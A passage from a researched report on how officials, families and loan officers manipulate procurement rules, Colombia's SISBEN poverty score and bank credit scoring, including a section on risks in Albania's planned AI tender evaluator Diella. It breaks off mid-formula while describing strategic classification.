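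Bunching therefore shows that officials avoided a procedure, but not why. Higher prices are only weak evidence of their motive, because an official with more discretion may be paying for better quality. Hidden owners and party connections are stronger evidence, since neither should improve a road or a computer system.

### How audits pushed Chilean buyers away from auctions

The Czech and Hungarian reforms gave officials a new way to avoid open tenders. In Chile, the exceptions already existed, and the new pressure came from auditors. Public bodies there spend most of their procurement money through scoring auctions open to any qualified firm. They can buy directly from a firm they choose if they cite one of 21 justifications, and about 80% of direct purchases need only one quote.

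Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that audits reduced public bodies' use of auctions. The government had been encouraging auctions, and the national comptroller, which audits public bodies, expected that audits would increase their use if they had any effect.

In 2011 and 2012, the comptroller used a secret score, based largely on size, to help decide which medium-risk bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cut-off were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit than those just below. Public bodies didn't know the score existed, so they couldn't try to stay under a cut-off, and a test found no bunching there. Later differences between the two groups should therefore be due to the audits.

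Bodies just above the cut-off reduced the share of their spending that went through auctions by 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points and increased the share spent on direct purchases by 6.1 to 7.7 points. The cut-off changed whether a body faced an audit in fewer than one case in five, so the effect of an actual audit must be several times larger. Simple scaling gives a fall in auctions of 38 to 49 points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable. A fall that large would be surprising, since auctions made up only about 64% of spending.

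Much of the change came from relabelling. Buyers justified more than half of the extra direct purchases as emergencies, which had previously accounted for only about 1% of spending. Auditors find it hard to check afterwards whether a purchase was urgent, and a buyer can make almost any purchase urgent by delaying it.

#### Why auctions produced more faults

The comptroller agreed to carry out extra audits in 2015 and record every check on 105 contracts.

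| Average per contract | Auction | Direct purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Faults found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

Auditors found about one fault for every 11 checks under both procedures, so officials don't seem to have been more careless in auctions. Auctions have more steps that can go wrong, and the auditors' checklist covered them in detail. About 90% of the extra checks concerned how the buyer awarded the contract, and the gap in checks hardly changed after accounting for the size and type of purchase.

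Officials had reason to care about these faults. In a later survey of 213 procurement officers, 66% expected a reprimand, though fewer than 20% thought dismissal or criminal penalties were very likely. Almost three-quarters considered the overall consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of their income.

#### Why this is strong evidence of displacement

The change in procedure followed the audits. The two groups did not clearly differ in the two years before the audits. A gap opened in the audit year and was widest around the end of that year, when most audits had finished. It was about half as large the following year, perhaps because many of the other bodies had by then been audited or heard about the audits.

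Gerardino and colleagues also tested other explanations. Total spending and the mix of products didn't change. Officers typically spent only five hours on an audit, so they were unlikely to have been too busy to hold auctions. They also couldn't expect auditors to leave them alone afterwards, since at least 44% of the audited bodies near the cut-offs faced another audit the next year.

The records cover both procedures, so the study can follow spending from one to the other, but it is less clear that corruption moved with it. An honest official tired of reprimands for paperwork has the same reason to avoid auctions as a corrupt one. New suppliers, large firms and firms from other regions became less likely to win, which fits favouritism but would also happen if officials simply asked a familiar local firm for a quote. Among products whose prices the researchers could measure, prices rose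 by 10% to 15% where auctions had declined most, but those products made up a tiny part of spending.

Auditors could remedy this by checking the same number of steps under each procedure, or by examining the reasons for direct purchases more closely. After seeing the results, the comptroller began to focus more of its audits on direct purchasing.

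## Albania's plan to have an AI evaluate public tenders

Albania's government wants an AI to do much of the work that gave officials in Guangdong, Hungary and Chile opportunities for manipulation. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet minister for public procurement. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Fourteen months later, the government was still preparing to build the system that would evaluate tenders.

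### What exists so far

Diella started as a chatbot in January 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). It helped people use e-Albania, the state's website for public services. Evaluating bids is a very different job, and the government has treated it as a separate project.

At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, Rama said local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for a new procurement platform. The World Bank had reviewed them and given its "no objection", an approval it issues for projects it helps finance. He said the government was "ready to move into the phase of building".

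The start date is unclear. Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) quotes the economy and innovation minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying on 7 October that the government expected to begin using AI in procurement that autumn. But an undated official notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn of the following year, which would be 2027 if the notice is from 2026.

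Rama then presented a new model of centralised purchasing on 17 November (date from Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). In the official text, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama says that the government is ready to begin building the platform and is still preparing Diella for its role, so no AI can be scoring bids on it yet. Ibrahimaj may have meant a smaller first step. At the press conference, Rama also alluded to work Diella had already done, without describing it, so some tool may already help officials with minor tasks.

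The government has also given different accounts of how much the AI will decide. In the November text, it promises that people will keep making the decisions, but according to a headline that month in 24 Orë's *Rama*, the prime minister is aiming for a procurement process run entirely through AI. A firm can still gain by bribing officials if they can overrule the AI's ranking. Otherwise, the result depends on whoever controls the specifications, the criteria and the software.

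### Who would control each stage

*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the non-profit European Movement Albania, examines the 2024 amendments to the country's procurement law. The amendments allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, freeze and unfreeze tenders after complaints, and monitor contracts. Brojka doesn't list scoring the bids in an ordinary tender among these uses, although Rama wants Diella to do it. The table combines these provisions with the government's statements. Some entries in the last column are inferences, because officials have described the AI's tasks in more detail than their own.

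| Stage | Planned role of the AI | Who would have control |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Market research | Ministries, working with the Central Purchasing Operator |
| Specifications | Drafting, and calculating the maximum price | Probably the Operator, which would approve the draft |
| Criteria and weights | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bid documents | Collecting company data from over 40 public registries | Registry staff, and bidders for the rest of the offer |
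| Scoring | Reviewing and evaluating offers | Whoever runs the AI, and officials who make the final decision |
| Contract changes | Monitoring performance | Probably the buyer and the winning firm |
| The AI's supply and upkeep | None | The state's technology agency, a new state company and any outside supplier |

The Central Purchasing Operator, a specialised state body, now runs tenders for the ministries. Rama said that ministers therefore "no longer have any connection whatsoever with tenders", but a ministry still has to say what it needs. A minister who wanted a particular firm to win could ask for something only that firm sells, and the AI would then write an accurate specification for that request.

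Parts of the plan could make manipulation harder. An agency in Colombia could stay under a threshold by writing down a lower estimate, which would be harder to do if software calculated the value from market prices. A central body that sees every ministry's purchases is also well placed to notice when someone has split a purchase in two.

The registries should help too. If the platform takes a firm's certificates straight from the official record, a forged copy is useless. However, anyone who could alter the record would then influence every tender that relied on it. A registry can also confirm only facts about the firm, such as whether it has paid its taxes. The firm presumably still sets its own price and writes its own work plan, and it can tailor both to suit the AI.

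After the contract is signed, the AI would check whether the firm keeps to it. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thinks AI is useful for tracking deadlines, but wants people to judge the quality of the work. Tracking deadlines would do little about a buyer who agrees to a higher price six months after signing, since that price would then be part of the contract.

### The investigation of the agency that built Diella

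The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and hosts Diella. The agency also runs e-Albania and buys much of the technology the state uses. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, is investigating how AKSHI bought some of that technology.

Prosecutors allege that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Prosecutors have also charged two technology company owners. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

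Politiko reports that prosecutors accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of creating the group and using violence and hostage-taking to manipulate tenders. Both initially escaped arrest. Police had caught Agasi by late August 2026, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

The allegations are unproven. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the four people they had charged, and the investigation was continuing. Diella's development was not among the tenders allegedly affected, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

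If the allegations are true, the case helps show what an AI evaluator could have prevented. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. According to Tirana Times' summary of SPAK's account, such threats secured contracts for preselected companies even where a complaint might have changed the ranking. SPAK also accuses three other businessmen of helping the scheme through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders.

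Even if nobody can intimidate Diella, people can still intimidate a rival bidder. An AI would have compared real and sham bids by the same rules and put the preselected company first. The 2024 amendments might make a forced withdrawal work faster, because software that unfreezes a tender once a complaint is settled would do so whatever the firm's reason for giving up. But Rama also wants to use AI to analyse risks, and one firm withdrawing a dozen appeals is an obvious pattern to look for.

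The investigation is more relevant to how the evaluator itself is bought and run. Someone has to buy the model, write its instructions, update it and keep its logs, and each of these jobs offers a way to influence every tender at once. In a contest as close as the roofing example, an update that slightly raised the AI's scores for bids like B's could change the winner, and the update would be hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance.

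In May 2026, Brojka understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement rather than use Diella. The agency had not answered Brojka's questions about it. The amended law doesn't cover how the state should procure or monitor such a system, or which institution is liable if it goes wrong.

Rama has since said that AKSHI will operate alongside a new, wholly state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, which is meant to recruit the best specialists and pay them more than any private firm does. Better pay may make bribes less tempting, but Rama did not say which of the two bodies would be able to change the AI once it was running, or who would check the changes. The clearest outside safeguard so far is the World Bank's review, which covered the platform's specifications before anyone had built it.

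### Would the plan reduce corruption?

The government mainly argues that the plan would make tenders traceable. Every step from market research to contract monitoring would take place on screen, and anyone who objected could have the process reviewed manually from the beginning. Firms would no longer go from office to office collecting paperwork, so officials would have fewer chances to ask them for money. Cheaper bidding might also attract more firms.

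Rama points to progress already made. Procedures without open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. In Albania, 23.5% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%, and the average tender attracted 3.7 bidders, compared with 3.2 in the EU. These are the government's own comparisons, and they cover a period before the AI platform existed. The bidder counts also include sham bidders. The rigged fertilizer tender in Guangdong had three bidders, so it would have appeared competitive in statistics like these.

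Brojka calls the claim that AI will reduce corruption unsubstantiated. The amendments list places to use AI without defining the problem it should solve. Brojka also worries that a model trained on past tenders influenced by hidden corruption may go on preferring the same suppliers and make the result look legitimate. When drafting specifications, a model trained on many tailored tenders might also include pointless requirements as standard, even if nobody bribes anyone. Brojka recommends removing suspect tenders from the data, but this only works for the ones somebody has noticed.

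The expert Brojka interviewed is more optimistic about scoring, and says AI could replace verbal judgements such as "sufficient" with numerical ones, leaving less room for outside influence. This is probably right, but anyone trying to fix the result would then have more to gain from influencing the choice of numerical rules.

*Government by AI* (2025), a blog post from the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes a hypothetical case in which Diella guides companies through their applications. A firm could ask it what losing bidders did right, or what to avoid in order to win, and then tailor its bid to the AI's criteria. Officials might approve odd results because people tend to trust automated decisions. A buyer has to publish its main criteria anyway, so the danger comes from what else the firm could learn, such as which phrases the model scores too highly.

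That tendency to trust the machine also weakens the promise of manual review. A complete log is only useful if someone has a reason to open it, and a losing bidder who believes the AI was impartial may never complain. U4 does see a benefit in this trust, because honest firms may have more confidence in the process if the AI applies consistent and transparent rules.

### Few rules for AI evaluators

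The United States also lacked detailed rules as of late October 2026, when no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Experts were urging the council responsible for federal purchasing rules to write some. Albania does have a law that mentions AI in procurement, but the law mostly just permits its use.

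EU law may not fill the gap. Albania will have to adopt the EU's AI Act to join the bloc, and the Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Brojka explains that a procurement system would count as high-risk only if it performed one of the tasks the Act lists, such as evaluating creditworthiness. Even then, it could be exempt if it only did preparatory work that a person later reviewed. The government's promise that people will make the decisions could therefore help the system avoid those duties, even if those people nearly always accept the AI's ranking.

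### A forecast without measurements

According to the news site Charter97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This seems doubtful, because the government was still preparing to build the platform almost a year later.

If the AI makes scoring harder to manipulate, people who want a particular winner will have more reason to influence the ministry's stated needs, the specifications, the registries, rival bidders or the AI's maintenance. For now, this is a prediction. The AKSHI allegations make some of these routes look realistic, but they concern tenders that no AI evaluated, so they can't show that an AI evaluator caused manipulation to move.

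Rama's figures on single bidders and uncompetitive procedures would not capture tailored specifications, complaints withdrawn under threat or price increases after signing. To measure displacement as Gerardino and colleagues did in Chile, researchers would need records of all three from before the AI starts work, and there is still time to collect them.

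## False answers in Colombia's poverty score

Albania's AI evaluator has no record yet, but Colombia has used a score to decide who gets public benefits since the mid-1990s, and people have manipulated it in several ways. The first version of the system, called SISBEN after the Spanish for "beneficiary selection system", scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance, and later other benefits such as housing improvements and food for the elderly.

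The score was a weighted average of a family's answers to about 24 questions on its housing, utilities, education, income and members. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the program that calculated the scores, so local officials couldn't set the criteria. But municipalities controlled most of the other steps. They decided when to hold interviews, sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and typed in the answers.

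Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied records from 1994 to 2003 for about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of the population.

### From extra interviews to lower scores

At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. This gave mayors an easy way to please voters, and interviews rose around mayoral elections, most visibly before the 1997 vote. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. Camacho and Conover call this behaviour strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since the families interviewed just before an election may well have been poor.

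Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials learned the exact formula from a presentation and a pamphlet. Voters were also finding out that they needed both an interview and a low score. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it. The table shows the estimated drop in the percentage of people at each score at the cut-off of 47.

| Year of interview | Drop at the cut-off (percentage points) |
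|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The drops before 1998 are too small to distinguish from zero. After 1998, the election-time spikes in interviews disappeared.

Manipulation therefore moved from the timing of interviews to the score's inputs, although nobody had made the timing harder to manipulate. Camacho and Conover explain the change with a model in which a mayor can win votes by holding more interviews or by lowering scores. Knowing the formula made it much easier to lower scores, while an interview alone was worth less to voters who understood the cut-off.

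### How the false scores got in

Camacho and Conover tested for the simplest way to cheat, typing a lower number over the real score, by recalculating the scores from the recorded answers. The housing and utilities parts matched for more than 99% of families, education for 97.5%, and the part covering income and family members for 89%. The distribution of recalculated scores also dropped sharply at 47, so in most municipalities the program had correctly scored false answers.

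Many of the mismatches came from the minimum wage, which someone in each municipality had to type into the program. The formula divided each person's income by this number. If a person earns 100,000 pesos a month and the minimum wage is 200,000, their income counts as 0.5. If the clerk types 250,000 instead, it counts as 0.4, and everyone else in the municipality also looks a fifth poorer. Discrepancies involving the minimum wage appeared in 720 municipalities, but no one can tell from the records which were accidents.

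A few places did overwrite scores. Four municipalities in one state recorded whole-number scores that the formula couldn't have produced, all below the cut-off. Eight municipalities gave about 14,000 families a score of zero, which real answers would almost never produce.

Officials could also find one set of answers that gave a low score and enter it repeatedly. To detect this, Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical scores on all four parts of the questionnaire. They flagged the places and months where such matches were most common, which covered about 415,000 people. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey. And 91% were interviewed after 1997, compared with the roughly 60% expected if interviews had been spread evenly over the ten years.

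In the most blatant case, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all scored 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, a pattern that families couldn't have arranged among themselves.

Most of the manipulation was less obvious. Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that three million people had their scores changed, and the 415,000 with suspicious answers are about a seventh of that number. Families or interviewers may have been responsible for many of the others. There were stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing children for the interview.

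### Evidence that politicians were involved

A mayor who lowers scores to win votes should do it more when the race is close. Camacho and Conover found this pattern by comparing elections within the same municipality. In the six months before an election, the excess of scores just below 47 was larger when the previous winner's lead had been smaller. A lead 18 percentage points smaller went with an increase of roughly 15% of the average excess. They found no clear link in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. Families lying for their own benefit would have little reason to do so mainly before close elections, so this suggests that politicians were involved. The main result is based on only 132 observations, so its exact size is uncertain.

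The excess was also smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, as one would expect if scrutiny discourages cheating. But the differences were tiny, at 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation increase in either measure. The municipalities compared may also differ in other ways, and the circulation figures date from 2004, after the interviews had ended. The abstract of the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011), still includes the finding on elections but not those on newspapers or community organisations.

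Camacho and Conover also tested several innocent explanations for the pile-up:

- **The formula.** It might have produced more scores just below 47 by chance. They counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found no jump at the cut-off.
- **The recession.** Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999. But when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain by lying, the scores ran smoothly past 47.
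- **Better targeting.** Municipalities might have become better at finding poor families. But the balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and the municipalities that interviewed later were not poorer.

A recession or better targeting would lower scores generally, but neither would create a sharp drop exactly at 47, starting just after officials learned the formula.

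It's less clear how much harm this did. Camacho and Conover put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget, but they accept that lowering a score could do good if the family was in need. People right at the cut-off lived on the equivalent of about $49 a month each, so those just above it were not well off either. Cofone and Strandburg wouldn't count it as gaming if a lowered score spared such a family an unjustified refusal. But a mayor who picks families for their votes has little reason to pick the neediest.

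### What happened when the formula became secret

The second version of SISBEN began in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. According to an April 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes, the government dropped income per person because it was easy to manipulate. The stratum, an official rating of the neighbourhood from 1 (poorest) to 6, became the most important factor. The government also restricted interviews during election campaigns and combined the municipal records in a national database.

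The note describes the second version as more robust than the first, without giving figures, but reports signs that people had begun to manipulate the stratum. The National Planning Department (DNP), which runs SISBEN, gives more detail in *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016). Families asked interviewers to record a lower stratum, and nobody checked. The national database at least let the DNP notice this quickly.

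The third version, in use from November 2011, dropped the stratum. In its note, the university had expected this version to be harder to manipulate, but by 2016 the DNP suspected that people were giving false answers about their homes and schooling. One type of dwelling made up no more than 7% of homes in a national survey, but in SISBEN it made up 24% in the 14 main cities, 32% in other urban areas and 43% in the countryside. One family's score fell from 12 to 5.1 when it reported moving from a house to a single room, with nothing else changed. Another's fell from 13.7 to 1.9 when it reported more members and a lower level of schooling for one of them.

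Municipal offices could calculate a preliminary score before sending their data to the DNP. Staff and families could therefore see which changes lowered the score without seeing the formula, much as firm B in the roofing example could run a thousand drafts through a copy of the town's scoring system. The DNP said it couldn't prevent this. Just eight variables made up half of the score, which also made it easier to work out what to change.

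A pile-up of scores at one cut-off would have been a poor test for this kind of manipulation, because each benefit now had its own cut-off and someone who knows only which answers help has good reason to push the score as low as possible. The number of people with scores below 30, low enough for nearly every national benefit, grew by about 13% a year up to 2015, while the number with scores from 30 to 50 fell by 1.7% a year. Manipulation may not explain all of this, because the people who joined later may have been poorer. Old data also kept scores low, since about 74% of people's records dated from 2011 or earlier and families whose lives had improved were afraid to update them.

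Across the first three versions, people found new answers to falsify whenever the government removed an easy one. But nobody measured the total amount of manipulation the same way each time, so it may still have fallen.

The university's main advice was to keep changing the index before people learn how to distort it. The law requires a review every three years, but the third version lasted more than nine years, until the fourth took effect in March 2021 (DNP slides, 2021).

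### Checking answers against other records

The fourth version is meant to predict how much income a household can generate. It replaces the 0–100 score with four groups. The Alcaldía de Cúcuta's *Sisben Abece* (2025) describes group A as extremely poor, B as poor, C as at risk of poverty and D as not poor.

The government also began to rely less on families' own answers. *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, describes a plan to compare SISBEN with at least 34 databases on topics such as tax, pensions, property, education and debt. An early comparison with health and pension records led the DNP to put 653,000 records "under verification" because the people in them seemed to have high incomes or to be dead.

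That is about 2% of everyone registered at the time, but some of these cases may not be cheating, since relatives may have failed to report a death. In one of the DNP's own examples, removing a dead woman from the records would have raised her household's score only from 4.9 to 6.3. But the checks will also miss many false answers, because about 47% of workers had informal jobs, and their earnings often leave no trace in tax or pension records.

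Unlike a secret formula, a comparison of records can expose a false answer no matter who entered it. If a clerk copied the same earnings into thousands of files, those earnings would conflict with the pension records of anyone with a formal job. But the comparison only works if the other records are right. In 2018, the DNP agreed to use data from the credit company Experian, including estimates of people's incomes. Experian accepts no liability for the accuracy of its data, and an honest family's answer could conflict with a wrong estimate.

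#### Fundación Karisma's objections

When Fundación Karisma asked how the new formula worked, the DNP refused to explain, saying that disclosure could lead people to falsify their information, which might threaten "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country". Experience with the first version gives the DNP some support, since scores piled up at 47 soon after officials learned the formula. But those officials also controlled the data entry, so the episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if families knew the formula and officials couldn't alter the answers.

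Lopez objects that people can't understand or challenge a score that may decide whether they get health care or a pension. The DNP can put a record under verification on nine grounds, the last being any other inconsistency it considers relevant. The municipality must then tell the person, and can order a new interview instead of removing them. This lets people correct a fact, but not find out whether the formula treated them properly. Lopez wants the government to explain each score, name the databases behind any suspicion and provide a way to contest it. Naming the databases would reveal little about the weights, so the DNP could probably do that and still keep the formula secret.

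Lopez also argues that the system has shifted from looking for the poor to looking for liars. People must accept that refusing to answer any question will keep them out, and that a false answer could lead to exclusion and legal action. Some have refused interviews for fear that their score would change. In another document, Fundación Karisma says Colombia's Constitutional Court has recognised that the rules do not capture the vulnerability of some social groups.

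The DNP's own figures support the concern about wrongful exclusion. For its 2016 diagnosis, it applied the third version's formula to national survey data. When it defined poverty by income, its estimate of exclusion errors, meaning poor people whose scores were too high for benefits, rose from 19.8% to 28.5% by 2015. Nobody answering that survey was trying to win a benefit, so the errors came mainly from the formula, and catching people who lie would not help these families.

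### The current version and its possible replacement

About 34 million people are now registered, according to El Cronista's *Es oficial millones de colombianos corren riesgo de ser eliminados del Sisben*. A record can be blocked when the DNP finds inconsistencies in the data, and the DNP has warned that it will delete anyone whose record stays blocked for three months or more. This will remove some false records, but also some honest people who don't notice the block or can't get it lifted in time.

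The previous government wanted to go further and replace SISBEN with a Universal Income Register. Trujillo Velásquez (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*, that the register would combine data from 47 public bodies. Families and interviewers would then have fewer answers to falsify, but mistakes in the official records would matter more.

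By September 2026, a new government was preparing a decree to keep SISBEN and delay the register until 2027 so that it could correct distortions in how households were classified (Erazo Velasquez, 2026, *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén*). Rios (2026), in *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?*, reported that the delay followed thousands of complaints. Yet on 11 October, Rodríguez Sánchez (2026), in *RUI*, still described the register as SISBEN's replacement, with a transition period ending on 31 October. The reports conflict on when, or whether, the register will replace SISBEN.

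There seems to be no study of the fourth version comparable to Camacho and Conover's, so it's hard to say whether the cross-checks have reduced manipulation or mostly changed which answers people falsify. The DNP could find out by extending its 2016 comparison of dwelling types to every question in the current version. If people now falsify answers that no database can check, those answers should be much more common in SISBEN than in surveys where nobody gains by lying.

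## Manipulated inputs in credit scoring, and an experiment in Kenya against them

In Colombia, municipal staff typed in the answers that decided who counted as poor, and mayors could win votes by lowering scores. Banks can create a similar conflict of interest. At one large European bank, a formula decided every consumer loan, but the loan officers who typed in customers' figures earned more when they lent more. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010. Officers couldn't overrule the formula, but when it rejected a customer, they could change the figures and run it again.

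The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), covers almost 250,000 applications and finds that manipulation was widespread among officers. Those with poor results manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The 2013 working paper shows in more detail how officers did it.

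### How officers got rejected loans approved

The bank rated each application from 1 (safest) to 24 by combining five scores. Four of them used an outside credit score, personal details such as age, and the bank's own records of the customer's savings and earlier loans, which officers had little room to alter. The fifth used income, expenses, assets and debts, and was much easier to manipulate.

Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving a customer's rating by one notch, so the main incentive was to get customers past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers against each other every week.

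An officer had to file documents such as a salary certificate, but the bank checked only a random sample, after it had granted the loans.

Berg and colleagues call each request for a rating a scoring trial. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application, but one risk-management system kept them all, and officers generally didn't know this. That system held 442,255 trials, or 1.83 per application. The table shows what one officer entered in May 2009 for a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000, when an application needed a rating of 11 or better.

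| Trial | Monthly income | Existing debts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,900 | €23,000 | Rejected, with a rating of 12 |
| 2 | €1,950 | €10,000 | Passed, with a rating of 11 |
| 3 | €1,950 | €19,000 | Rejected |
| 4 | €1,950 | €10,000 | Passed, and the officer made the loan |

A change from €23,000 to €19,000 could be an honest correction, but it is hard to explain in the same way why the officer went back to €10,000 after €19,000 had failed.

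### What happened when the cut-off moved

On 1 January 2009, worried about the financial crisis, the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11. It didn't change the formula or the officers' lending targets, so the officers had to lend the same amount to fewer eligible customers.

Before the change, applications first rated 14, which just passed, went through 2.09 trials on average, while those first rated 15, which just failed, went through 3.23. Customers one rating apart are fairly similar, but an officer had much more to gain from changing the figures of the one who had failed. After the change, the jump moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 trials at a rating of 11 and 2.76 at 12.

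Applications first rated 12 passed under the old cut-off but failed under the new one, and their average number of trials rose by 0.83. Applications first rated 15 or worse went through fewer trials than before, presumably because they were now too far from the cut-off to be worth the effort. An initial rejection was associated with about 30% more trials, after accounting for differences between customers, loans and officers.

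Officers also made more attempts for larger loans, which earned them more. They made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on the bank's own records.

### Corrections or false figures?

A loan officer who sees a surprising rejection may honestly check for typing errors. If the extra trials mostly corrected such errors, loans that needed many trials should be no riskier than others with the same final rating. Berg and colleagues tested this by comparing the share of loans that defaulted within a year.

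| Loans | One or two trials | Three or more trials |
|---|---|---|
| All, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Rated 14, the cut-off before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

For individual ratings, the difference was clear only at the cut-off, where a small change in the figures could have turned a rejection into a loan. An application's first rating also helped predict default, but the improvement between its first and last ratings did not. If officers had been correcting errors, the improvement should have helped predict default too.

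Defaults were higher when officers spent less time on each trial, and when they had reduced the debts or expenses recorded for a customer. An officer needs a document to support added income, but not to leave out a debt.

Most of the borrowers with three or more trials still repaid in the first year, and some of their extra trials were probably honest. A practised officer may also know which figures to enter the first time, so manipulation may not produce extra trials. Consistent with this, loans from officers who had run many trials in the previous three months defaulted more often, even after accounting for the number of trials on the loan itself.

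The study shows that when the cut-off moved, manipulation moved with it, and that a formula alone couldn't protect the bank while officers controlled some of the inputs and earned more by lending more. It doesn't compare these officers with ones who decided loans by judgement, so it can't show whether the formula reduced manipulation overall.

### Changing the incentives or checking the figures

Berg and colleagues advise banks either to avoid skewed incentives or to have reliable ways to detect false figures. Separate evidence that the incentives matter comes from a controlled experiment reported in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), in which pay based on loan volume led to more new loans but also a higher default rate.

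In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found that internal control in small-business lending led loan officers to propose inflated credit ratings. An officer who expects a reviewer to lower a client's rating may propose a higher one to compensate.

The European bank kept a complete record of trials, a promising source of evidence that its risk managers rarely used. They could have searched it for customers whose debts fell by half within minutes of a rejection. This check would probably work best at first, because officers who knew about the record could work out suitable figures before the first trial and leave no suspicious sequence. Checking debts against another lender's records would be harder for officers to evade.

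### Borrowed credit history

Borrowers can also raise a score without anyone entering a false figure. In the United States, a credit-card holder can add someone as an authorised user, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. Credit bureaus often include the account in that person's file, along with its history from before they joined. Parents add their children as authorised users to help them start a credit record. Some companies sell the same arrangement to strangers, and pay cardholders with long, clean records to add the buyers to their cards.

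The gain from borrowed history is largest when a lender knows least about the borrower's own behaviour. US scores depend partly on the average age of a person's accounts. If a borrower with a single one-year-old card joins a 19-year-old account, the average age rises from 1 year to 10. For a borrower who already has nine accounts with an average age of 9 years, joining the same account raises the average only to 10.

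FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next scoring model would ignore authorised-user accounts. This would have ended the benefit of buying access to a stranger's account, but it would also have removed useful history for people who share a husband's or wife's card. US fair-lending rules require lenders that consider credit history to take account of cards that spouses share. In 2008, FICO said the model would count authorised-user accounts after all, but would reduce the benefit of buying access to one. Its later models also count them, and FICO doesn't publish exactly how it distinguishes family members from paying strangers.

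A cross-check like Colombia's would not expose this practice, because the account exists and its owner did pay on time. The account is misleading because it suggests that the borrower would also pay on time.

### Choosing a rule with manipulation in mind

A lender can predict how people will respond to a scoring rule and choose the weights that will work best after they have responded, instead of trying to catch every manipulated input. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. The lender first publishes the rule. People then change their features, the facts about them that the rule uses, if the benefit is worth the effort and expense.

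Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, turned the idea into a method that they could test on real people. Suppose a rule gives w points for each unit of a feature, and it costs a person cz²/2 to change that feature by z units. The person gains wz − cz²/2, which is highest when

z = w / c

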